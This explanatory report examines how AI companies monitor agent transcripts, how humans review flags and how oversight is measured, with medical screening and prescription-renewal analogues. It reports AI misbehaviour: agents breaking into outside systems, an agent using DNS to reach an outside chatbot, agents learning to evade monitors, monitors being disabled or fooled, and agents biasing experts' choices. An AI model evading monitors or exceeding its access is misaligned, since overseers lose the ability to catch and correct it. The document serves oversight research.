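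Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues calculate it from the number flagged. If the 100,000 flagged transcripts are 0.2% of the total, the total is 50 million, and if they are 0.1%, it is 100 million.

| Stage at Anthropic | Transcripts a week | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI monitor reads | 50–100 million | 100% |
| AI monitor flags | about 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
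| People read | about 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

In dedicated safety reviews, people therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and one in every one to two million transcripts overall. Employees also see agents' work during routine supervision, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists other safeguards, including sandboxes and reviews of pull requests.

The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In August 2026, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

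OpenAI's monitor reads the full conversation between user and agent, reportedly within 30 minutes of its end, and notifies a person of anything concerning. That person is supposed to recognise a false alarm quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Judging by figures OpenAI published in March 2026, the system escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' trajectories (the full sequence of steps an agent takes on a task). At 10 million trajectories a week, people would receive between 100 and 1,000.

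OpenAI's rate is at least ten times Anthropic's, but this is weak evidence that people at OpenAI check more. OpenAI's figure covers coding agents and counts cases sent for review, while Anthropic's covers a whole platform and counts cases people read. OpenAI also monitors only "most" of the settings where it uses its frontier models, so its percentage excludes some activity.

Monitoring whole trajectories matters most for agents that work for a long time, because a reviewer that judges each step separately can approve a long series of harmless-looking steps that together produce an unwanted result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that no pre-deployment test had captured. OpenAI paused access,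 wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole trajectories before letting some employees use the model again.

### What the flags leave out

People who read only flagged cases see the monitor's false alarms but not its misses. Suppose a monitor reads 100 million transcripts a week and flags 100,000, and people somehow have time to read every flag. The two situations below would look identical to them:

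| | Rare misbehaviour, good monitor | Common misbehaviour, poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious cases the monitor flags | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 99,100 | 99,100 |
| Serious cases the monitor misses | 100 | 9,100 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 91% |

In both situations, 0.9% of the flags are justified. Reading more flags would make that percentage more precise, but it would not help anyone tell whether the miss rate is 10% or 91%.

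A random sample of unflagged transcripts could distinguish them, though it would have to be large because serious cases are rare in both. Pistillo and colleagues say that people at both companies read subsets of flagged cases, but mention no random sample of unflagged transcripts at either. Whether such a sample exists matters more than the percentage of transcripts reviewed. Fifty transcripts a week is a tiny share of the total, but if people chose some of them at random from those the monitor passed, a year of reading would at least put an upper limit on the rate of serious misbehaviour among passed transcripts.

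These readers see only the transcripts that the monitor flags. If Anthropic adjusted the monitor using only their judgments, it could learn which harmless transcripts to stop flagging, but it would get no examples of the serious ones it had missed. It would flag fewer transcripts, and its miss rate might stay the same or rise.

Incidents that AI monitoring misses are sometimes found by other means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates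 AI models, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter first selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring but doesn't show that the miss rate is low. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by one outside partner and had the same cause, a mistaken connection to the internet. A different kind of break-in might leave different traces. And because Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models, it may have shared some of their errors.

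### Pressure on the monitor

Offline monitoring gives agents less opportunity to learn how to evade the monitor than the permission systems do, because an agent that has finished its task may never find out that it was flagged. But agents can still learn to evade the monitor if developers use its verdicts in training.

Anthropic took account of this when it built a classifier for its riskier training environments, where models practise tasks for reward. The company modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Some of the riskiest environments stayed paused until people could review them.

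Selection is harder to avoid, because when a monitor catches a new kind of failure, developers naturally change the model and check whether the failure has stopped. If they judge success by the number of flags, they will keep changes that make failures either rarer or harder to notice. OpenAI's new tests for its long-running model provide a second source of evidence, which helps to the extent that the tests don't share the monitor's weaknesses.

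### Summaries and human readers

Anthropic uses recursive summarisation between the monitor's flag and the human reader. A model condenses material and then condenses the resulting summaries. A detail lost from an early summary can't return in a later one. If an agent deleted a file and altered the log that would have recorded the deletion, a reader who saw this summarised as "removed temporary files" would have no reason to open the transcript.

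Anthropic's risk report covers evaluations of the offline monitor, but the company "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at either company, although outside testers have searched both companies' automatic approval systems for weaknesses. The companies could measure how well the whole chain works, including the human reviewers, by deliberately planting errors for it to catch.

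The gap matters because every step can lose cases. If a monitor flags 90% of serious cases, the filters and summaries preserve 80% of those, and readers recognise 70% of what reaches them, the whole process catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Someone who knew only the monitor's result would expect 90%. The middle step probably deserves the most attention, since it reduces 100,000 transcripts to 50. If it chose at random, only one flagged case in 2,000 would reach a person, so whether a serious case is seen depends almost entirely on how well this step ranks the transcripts.

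Human readers may do better here than the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, who approved most of the dangerous commands. Fifty transcripts a week is about ten per working day for the whole company, which leaves time for careful reading. But an agent's transcript can be very long, and a reader who starts from a model's summary is likely to focus on the parts the summary mentions.

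### What outsiders have checked

Claude and METR have each assessed the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's risk report. Claude's assessment appears in the report itself. METR published its own in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic's comments, METR clarified and reworded some of the text but did not change its conclusions.

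A review of this kind can find a weak argument or a missing safeguard, but not how many serious cases the monitors miss, because the reviewers had the company's description of the monitoring and not the transcripts. Monitors can also fail completely. Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring", and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher working inside the company disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

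Anthropic plans to give outsiders much more access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators from several independent organisations would work inside Anthropic to verify its safety practices, report incidents and track these figures. They would have access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could therefore draw their own random sample of unflagged transcripts, which would give them evidence they could not get from reviewing the company's written argument.

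### From flag to action

A monitor that reads finished work can limit damage only if someone acts on its flags. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until 2.5 hours after the review began.

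If the 2.5 hours began when the person started reviewing, the agent ran for up to 168 minutes after the behaviour, 150 of them after the review began. A monitor that flagged the behaviour instantly would have shortened this by at most 15 minutes. OpenAI could save more time by giving the reviewer clear authority to pause a run before fully understanding it, since a mistaken pause usually causes only some delay.

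At Anthropic, people almost always read a transcript within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. This is soon enough to discover that a model has a bad habit and change its instructions, but far too slow to interrupt an agent that is copying data to an outside server. Anthropic therefore depends on sandboxes and blocking classifiers to prevent irreversible harm.

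Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge of flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read only 50 a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. The example is less alarming than it appears, because Anthropic's monitor already flags 100,000 transcripts in an ordinary week and people never read most of them. Reviewers could also stop the agents responsible without reading all 5,000 flags first, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. The greater danger is probably that the surge would hide an unrelated case, or that the filters would treat thousands of similar flags as a fault in the monitor.

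### Why the companies rely on machine readers

No company could hire enough people to read everything the monitors read. At five minutes per transcript, reading 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would take between 100,000 and 210,000 full-time employees. Even a single project can produce too much for people to read. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI in 88 hours produced 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read.

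Full coverage makes up for a lot of inaccuracy. Suppose again that 1,000 of 100 million transcripts contain something serious. A monitor that misses half of them still finds 500. Perfectly accurate people reading 50 random transcripts a week would find one about every 40 years. Replacing some of the monitors' work with human reading would therefore catch less misbehaviour and make the companies less safe. Human reading is valuable mainly because it shows how far to trust the monitors, and 50 well-chosen transcripts can be more useful for that than the 50 a model rates most suspicious.

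Monitoring is only part of Anthropic's case. The company also argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if a model has known faults or faults that appear only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown.

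That ranking is sensible, since a model that is badly misaligned everywhere may also be trying to evade the monitor. But the parts of the argument are not fully independent. Anthropic thinks such misalignment is unlikely partly because of its experience with earlier models. To the extent that this experience consists of what monitors caught, a high miss rate would make the models look safer and the monitors look more effective than they are.

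### The Handoff argument

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the process by which AI companies delegate all of AI research and development to agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing the work, and deciding what to do next. Handoff would be complete when agents developed their successors without any human direction, review or authorisation. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect this in 2027 or 2028.

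Their argument starts from the fact that no developer can yet guarantee that its agents pursue the intended goals. A misaligned agent doing AI research could influence the next model's training data or sabotage the tests meant to expose its faults. The next model might then be misaligned too, and more capable. If other AI systems do most of the reviewing, people may not notice until several generations of models have inherited the problem.

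The companies have a strong reason to keep reducing human review. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, states that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 20 are human review. Dropping the review would make the project 1.25 times as fast. If agents then do the other 80 hours' work in 8, the project takes 28 hours, and dropping the review would make it 3.5 times as fast. The review is as useful as before, but it now takes up most of the project's time. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

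The evidence is strongest for the first two parts of Handoff. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was merging in November 2026, and the review figures show that people read little of the agents' activity for safety. The evidence is weaker for decisions. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and take this as a sign that important decisions are passing to agents. But Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that an agent does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. Anthropic also reports that Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that senior people still make the major decisions on whether to train or release a model.

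The tiny percentages of transcripts that people review can also be misleading. If agents did twice as much harmless work and people still read only 50 transcripts, the percentage would halve although oversight was no worse. Pistillo and colleagues propose that governments collect the share of planted faults that get past both monitors and people, the time from an agent's action to a human remedy, and a list of the decisions each company reserves for people. These measures would reveal much more than the percentage does, and a company could report them to a government confidentially if publishing them would help an attacker.

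### Who makes the final decision

Reserving a decision for a person protects people only if that person's judgment is partly independent of the agent's. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this at Anthropic in 2026, in a trial of how AI agents influence experts' judgments about research. They secretly assigned each agent an option to favour. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time.

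The size of the agent's influence depends on what people would have chosen without it. If the two options were equally attractive, people would have picked the favoured one half the time anyway. The agent would then need to determine the choice in 72% of cases to produce the result, since 72% plus half of the remaining 28% is 86%. If people would have picked the favoured option 70% of the time anyway, the agent would need to determine the choice in only about 53% of cases. Either would be a large effect for an adviser whose bias the decision-maker didn't know about.

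The trial shows that an agent's preference can pass unchanged through human sign-off at the end of a process. Pistillo and colleagues connect this result to a 1997 paper on authority in organisations, in which Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argue that people with the formal right to decide tend to ratify what those who prepare the options propose. In off-switch game terms, a person who knows only what the agent chose to report adds little information, so there is little value in asking them. The trial doesn't show that agents at Anthropic have hidden preferences, because the researchers supplied the preferences. Following an agent's advice also isn't always careless, since the advice may be good.

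People can protect their judgment by writing down a provisional choice before they see the agent's recommendation, or by getting some of the facts from a source the agent doesn't control. Both take time, which is practical for a decision to release a model but impossible for thousands of smaller decisions, so companies need to say in advance which decisions require these steps. In November 2026 Anthropic was considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but had not yet said which ones.

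## Breast screening and prescription renewals

In medicine, a patient's later health can show whether an approval was a mistake. A cancer that radiologists miss often keeps growing until someone diagnoses it, whereas nobody may ever look again at a transcript that an AI monitor wrongly passes. In two recent cases, a model took over part of a medical professional's check. A Swedish trial let software decide which breast scans needed a second radiologist, and Utah agreed to let an AI system move in stages towards renewing prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

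### A score in place of a second reader

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second may catch a cancer that the first misses, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) reports that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists for this. Lund University's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

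*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read every scan, and a second read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

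| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. If every scan in the standard group had exactly two readings, scans in the AI group averaged 1.12, so about one in eight went to a second radiologist.

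### Cancers found between screenings

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They matter because they reveal missed cancers, such as one in a scan that scored 3 and that its only reader cleared.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial doesn't establish that the AI caused the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and a difference this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nonetheless reported it as a reduction caused by the AI. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. That result is still valuable, because it means that removing nearly half the reading did not cause a large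 rise in missed cancers.

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers would also have fallen by about 75. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden for longer. Some would have appeared at a later screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have harmed the woman. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

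Some interval cancers aren't reader mistakes, because the tumour was invisible or absent at the time of the scan. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers and sort the scans into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs, and those with signs the original readers should have caught. Conversely, a slow-growing cancer that a reader misses may not surface within two years. The interval cancer rate therefore measures misses only approximately, but randomisation makes the comparison between the groups fair because both should contain a similar mix of tumours.

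The length of follow-up also changes the apparent miss rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months and found a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first radiologist and 54.1% for Google's mammography AI. These figures are lower than MASAI's partly because they describe a single reader and partly because more cancers appear over a longer follow-up.

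### Changes in scans and software

Although Transpara is a fixed proxy, its error rate should stay about the same until the scans, the women or the software change, because tumours don't adapt to take on shapes it overlooks and women have no reason to seek a falsely low score.

British researchers encountered such a change when testing Google's system. They first ran it on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, where it did not affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold at which the system flagged a scan. Under MASAI's rule, a similar shift could send too many scans to a second reader, which wastes time, or too few, which removes a safeguard.

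A hospital could notice part of this problem within weeks by tracking the share of scans that score 10. If the share halved after the hospital bought a new scanner, staff could investigate without waiting two years for interval cancers to appear. A steady share is weaker evidence, because the software could be giving the same number of 10s to the wrong scans.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 of the screening software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the new version and 45.0% with the old one. The update therefore improved recognition of the cancers that radiologists already caught, but not of those they had missed. Similarly, an approval model tested only against past human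 decisions can appear to improve without getting better at catching the errors that humans missed.

Delayed evidence also goes out of date. Gommers and colleagues published results in 2026 from scans taken in 2021 and 2022, so a hospital that installs a newer version of the AI system has to assume that the trial's result still applies.

### Radiologists who read less

Radiologists who read fewer scans may become worse at reading them, and a hospital would need those radiologists if the software failed. MASAI wasn't designed to measure this loss of skill. If the same radiologists read scans for both groups, any loss would have affected both groups and would not show in the comparison.

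Radiologists do 44% less reading in the AI group, but they may lose less practice than that. Under double reading, screening 1,000 women detects 5 cancers. Two radiologists see each one, so 10 of their 2,000 readings are of a detected cancer. In the AI group, screening detects 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If 87% of these score 10 and go to two radiologists, about 12 of the 1,120 readings are of a detected cancer. Radiologists would then see at least as many cancers as before, but far fewer normal scans. A greater danger may be that they come to rely on the score and look less closely at scans the software rates as safe.

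The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The doctors had also used AI as an aid during examinations, which is different from reading fewer scans.

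Screening programmes could test for the same effect by regularly giving radiologists a random set of scans without scores. Sending some low-scoring scans to a second reader would also show what the single readers were missing, years before interval cancers revealed it.

### Utah's staged agreement

In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI chatbot answers health questions, and the prescription service opened in January 2026. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with other regulators to suspend a rule for a limited trial.

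A patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It can then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the title that the signed text still carries, sets out three phases:

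| Phase | What doctors check | When they check it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the Office must approve the move to phase two. Each group must qualify separately for release from review, as Meta's runbooks do. The list has about 190 drugs, so the original 250 patients might have produced one or two examples of some drugs and none of others. Whether 250 per group is enough depends on how rare serious errors are and how similar the drugs in a group are. The agreement's list puts the hay fever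 tablet cetirizine in the same class as prednisone, a steroid that needs much closer supervision.

Doctronic may not start a new prescription, change a dose, or renew controlled substances or injectable drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that the list of drugs Doctronic may renew also excludes those that need routine laboratory tests. But it proposes requiring recent test results before Doctronic renews certain blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, so the original list still included some drugs that need tests.

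### What the doctors and the AI agree on

Early results cover the first five months, when doctors still checked everything. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

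The 97% figure makes the AI look better because only the objections received a second opinion, which could raise the figure but not lower it. If a second doctor had also examined the 91 approvals out of every 100 recommendations and objected to 9% of them, only about 83 of the 100 would have had two approvals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* makes a fairer comparison when it says that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another.

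Agreement between the doctor and the AI still can't reveal an error they share. The reviewers judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had collected. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not laboratory results or hospital notes. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, the AI may recommend the usual drug, and a careful doctor may approve it because the doctor doesn't know about the disease either. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

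The Office considered requiring access to patients' full medical records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them instead, because a requirement might exclude the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. It also noted that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without full records, and that estimates link missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. These are good reasons to compare Doctronic with ordinary care rather than with an ideal doctor. But the Office concedes in its memorandum that the pilot treats long-term conditions, for which a patient's recent history matters most.

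Utah has no equivalent of the interval cancer count. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who suffers internal bleeding may go to a hospital where the staff don't know who renewed the blood thinner. The state could look for such cases by randomly assigning willing patients to Doctronic or ordinary renewal and comparing the two groups' hospital admissions. It could also count missed doses, since needlessly refusing a renewal can cause harm too.

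### Patients and companies that adapt

Unlike a tumour, a patient has reasons to influence the decision. The Office wants Doctronic to ask people on blood thinners about unusual bruising, bleeding and recent surgery, and to send anyone who answers yes to a doctor. A patient who is short of time or money may learn that answering "no" is the quickest way to get the medicine. Even patients who would report anything they considered serious might stop mentioning small bruises after the first one leads to an appointment.

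Some people will try to manipulate the system, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* mentions this concern about patients with substance use disorders. An outside team that attacked the system on behalf of either the state or the company found potential weaknesses. Excluding controlled substances removes much of the motive, and identity checks make it harder to try again under another name. Doctors also rely on what patients tell them, but a doctor who knows the patient may notice when an answer doesn't fit.

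Doctronic can also change how often its AI escalates. Doctors called 31% of its escalations for clinical reasons overly cautious, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients who would otherwise wait for medicine they should have. But Doctronic also saves a doctor's time whenever it avoids an escalation, and the share of requests that the AI approves is one of the agreement's official benchmarks. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the Office's statement that it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less.

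Any such change also weakens the evidence from phase one. If doctors check 250 renewals and the company then makes the system more permissive, the doctors will have checked the decisions of a stricter system than the one in use. The newly approved cases are the ones that need checking, because they are close to the boundary and the old version would have sent them to a doctor. A 5–10% random sample would include few of them.

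### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April recommending that it suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and that patients who skip this reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

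The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the programme was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every renewal. This answers the objection only for phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen once those reviews stopped.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in June that agreement rates alone can't show that the system is safe to work independently. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which could inflate the agreement rate if doctors see the AI's answer before forming their own. The American Medical Association objected that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", as Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* Supporters of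 medical AI reply that doctors are protecting their income. Doctors and Doctronic both have an interest in the outcome, but that isn't evidence about whether the renewals are safe.

In response to the criticism, the state removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list, and the board now has a working group that reviews proposals with the Office. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the Office has to decide whether to continue it.

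### Who is liable

Doctronic's terms of service originally said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for prescription renewals. It now says companies in its trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance covering AI or set aside their own funds.

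Every renewal also goes out under a licensed doctor's name. The Office says the usual licensing standards still apply to these doctors, but the agreement suspends enforcement of several standards against a doctor who is involved only as the named prescriber. The state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline the doctor for lending their name to a decision they never saw, though an injured patient could still sue. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), says courts have not yet worked out whether the company takes on the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has.

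In October, Utah extended the approach by approving three more trials that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the Office published in November. The draft would make companies answerable as healthcare providers, with no protection from malpractice claims. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The review of Doctronic's renewals in phase one would meet that definition, but a doctor's check after the pharmacy has the prescription would not.

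## How many human checks are enough

In Utah, doctors must check 250 of Doctronic's prescriptions in each group of medicines before the company can prescribe without a doctor's prior approval. Whether 250 is enough depends on what the checks are for. A few dozen random checks will usually expose a system that fails often, but measuring how often it fails takes hundreds. Checking a small share of a system's work can also deter misconduct if the system responds to penalties. No practical number of checks can show that a very rare disaster won't happen.

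### Finding at least one fault

Suppose a share f of an AI system's actions are faulty, and a person examines n actions chosen at random. The chance that none of them is faulty is (1 − f)^n. To find at least one fault with probability c, the person needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

checks, rounded up to a whole number.

| Share of actions that are faulty | 50% chance of finding one | 90% | 95% | 99% |
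|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 230,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of actions. If 1% are faulty, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding a fault among 100,000 actions or among 100 million, and even a batch of 1,000 needs about 260. A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the number of checks. In the last phase of Utah's agreement, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. At 5%, they would check only 10 renewals in a month with 200, and would find no errors about a third of the time even if 10% of renewals were faulty. If there were 20,000 renewals, they would check 1,000 and almost certainly find an error even if the error rate were 1%.

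If the checks find no faults, the same formula gives a 95% upper limit on the fault rate. Setting (1 − f)^n to 0.05 gives nf ≈ 3 when f is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore 3/n, which is the rule of three used for Meta's runbooks. If doctors found no serious error in 250 prescriptions, the true rate could still be 1.2%. One error would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.9%. The rule assumes that the checked cases are a random sample of those it will apply to, and a service's first 250 prescriptions may differ from its later ones.

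Reading 50 random transcripts a week can detect a widespread problem but provides almost no evidence about a rare one. If one in 100,000 of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitor passes hides a serious problem, reviewers would find one about every 38 years, and would need 115 years for a 95% chance of finding any. If they read 2,600 transcripts over a year and found no serious problems, the upper limit on the rate would be about one in 870. At 50 million transcripts a week, there could still be about 58,000 serious cases weekly.

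### Checkers who miss faults

The table assumes that people recognise every fault they look at. If they catch only a share h, each check finds a fault with probability f·h, which replaces f in the formula. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of cases takes about 2,200 checks instead of 299. A checker who spent seven times as long on each case and caught every fault would reach the same 95% chance in slightly less total time.

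A fault that stays in place, such as a mistaken exception in an AI reviewer's rules, gives checkers more than one chance to catch it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and spots 80% of their deficiencies. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit and 69% over three. When an agent wipes a server, the auditor has only one chance to catch it, after the damage has happened.

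The chance of catching a problem depends on the number of controls inspected multiplied by the detection rate, so inspecting 10 controls at 80% detection gives the same 40% chance as inspecting 8 at 100%. Better detection is therefore the right choice only where it costs less than more inspections, as it may when software can do the checking. The book concludes more broadly that auditors should improve detection or choose better targets instead of doing more audits.

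More checks can't help with faults that the checkers have no means of seeing, so the only remedy is to give them better information. A doctor who lacks a patient's kidney results has an h of zero for mistakes that depend on them, whether the doctor reviews 250 prescriptions or 250,000.

### Measuring an error rate

An organisation may need to know how often its AI reviewer or judge is wrong. With human checks alone, measuring a 10% error rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 140 random cases, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 860. Halving the margin requires four times as many checks. Even 860 checks is far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons that developers may need to train a reward model.

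Prediction-powered inference gets more out of the same human work by also using the AI's verdicts on all the cases that nobody checked. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) traces the method to a paper by Angelopoulos and co-authors in *Science*. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives, the estimate is

AI's average over all cases − average of (AI verdict − human verdict) over the human sample.

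For example, suppose an AI judge labels 8% of 100,000 actions harmful. People then label a random 500 of them, with these results:

| | People say harmful | People say harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI says harmful | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| AI says harmless | 24 | 434 | 458 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

In the sample, the AI's rate is 8.4% and the human rate is 12%, so the AI's rate is 3.6 points too low. Adding 3.6 points to the AI's overall rate of 8% gives a corrected rate of 11.6%. This correction removes the AI's bias, however large, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the AI's average error.

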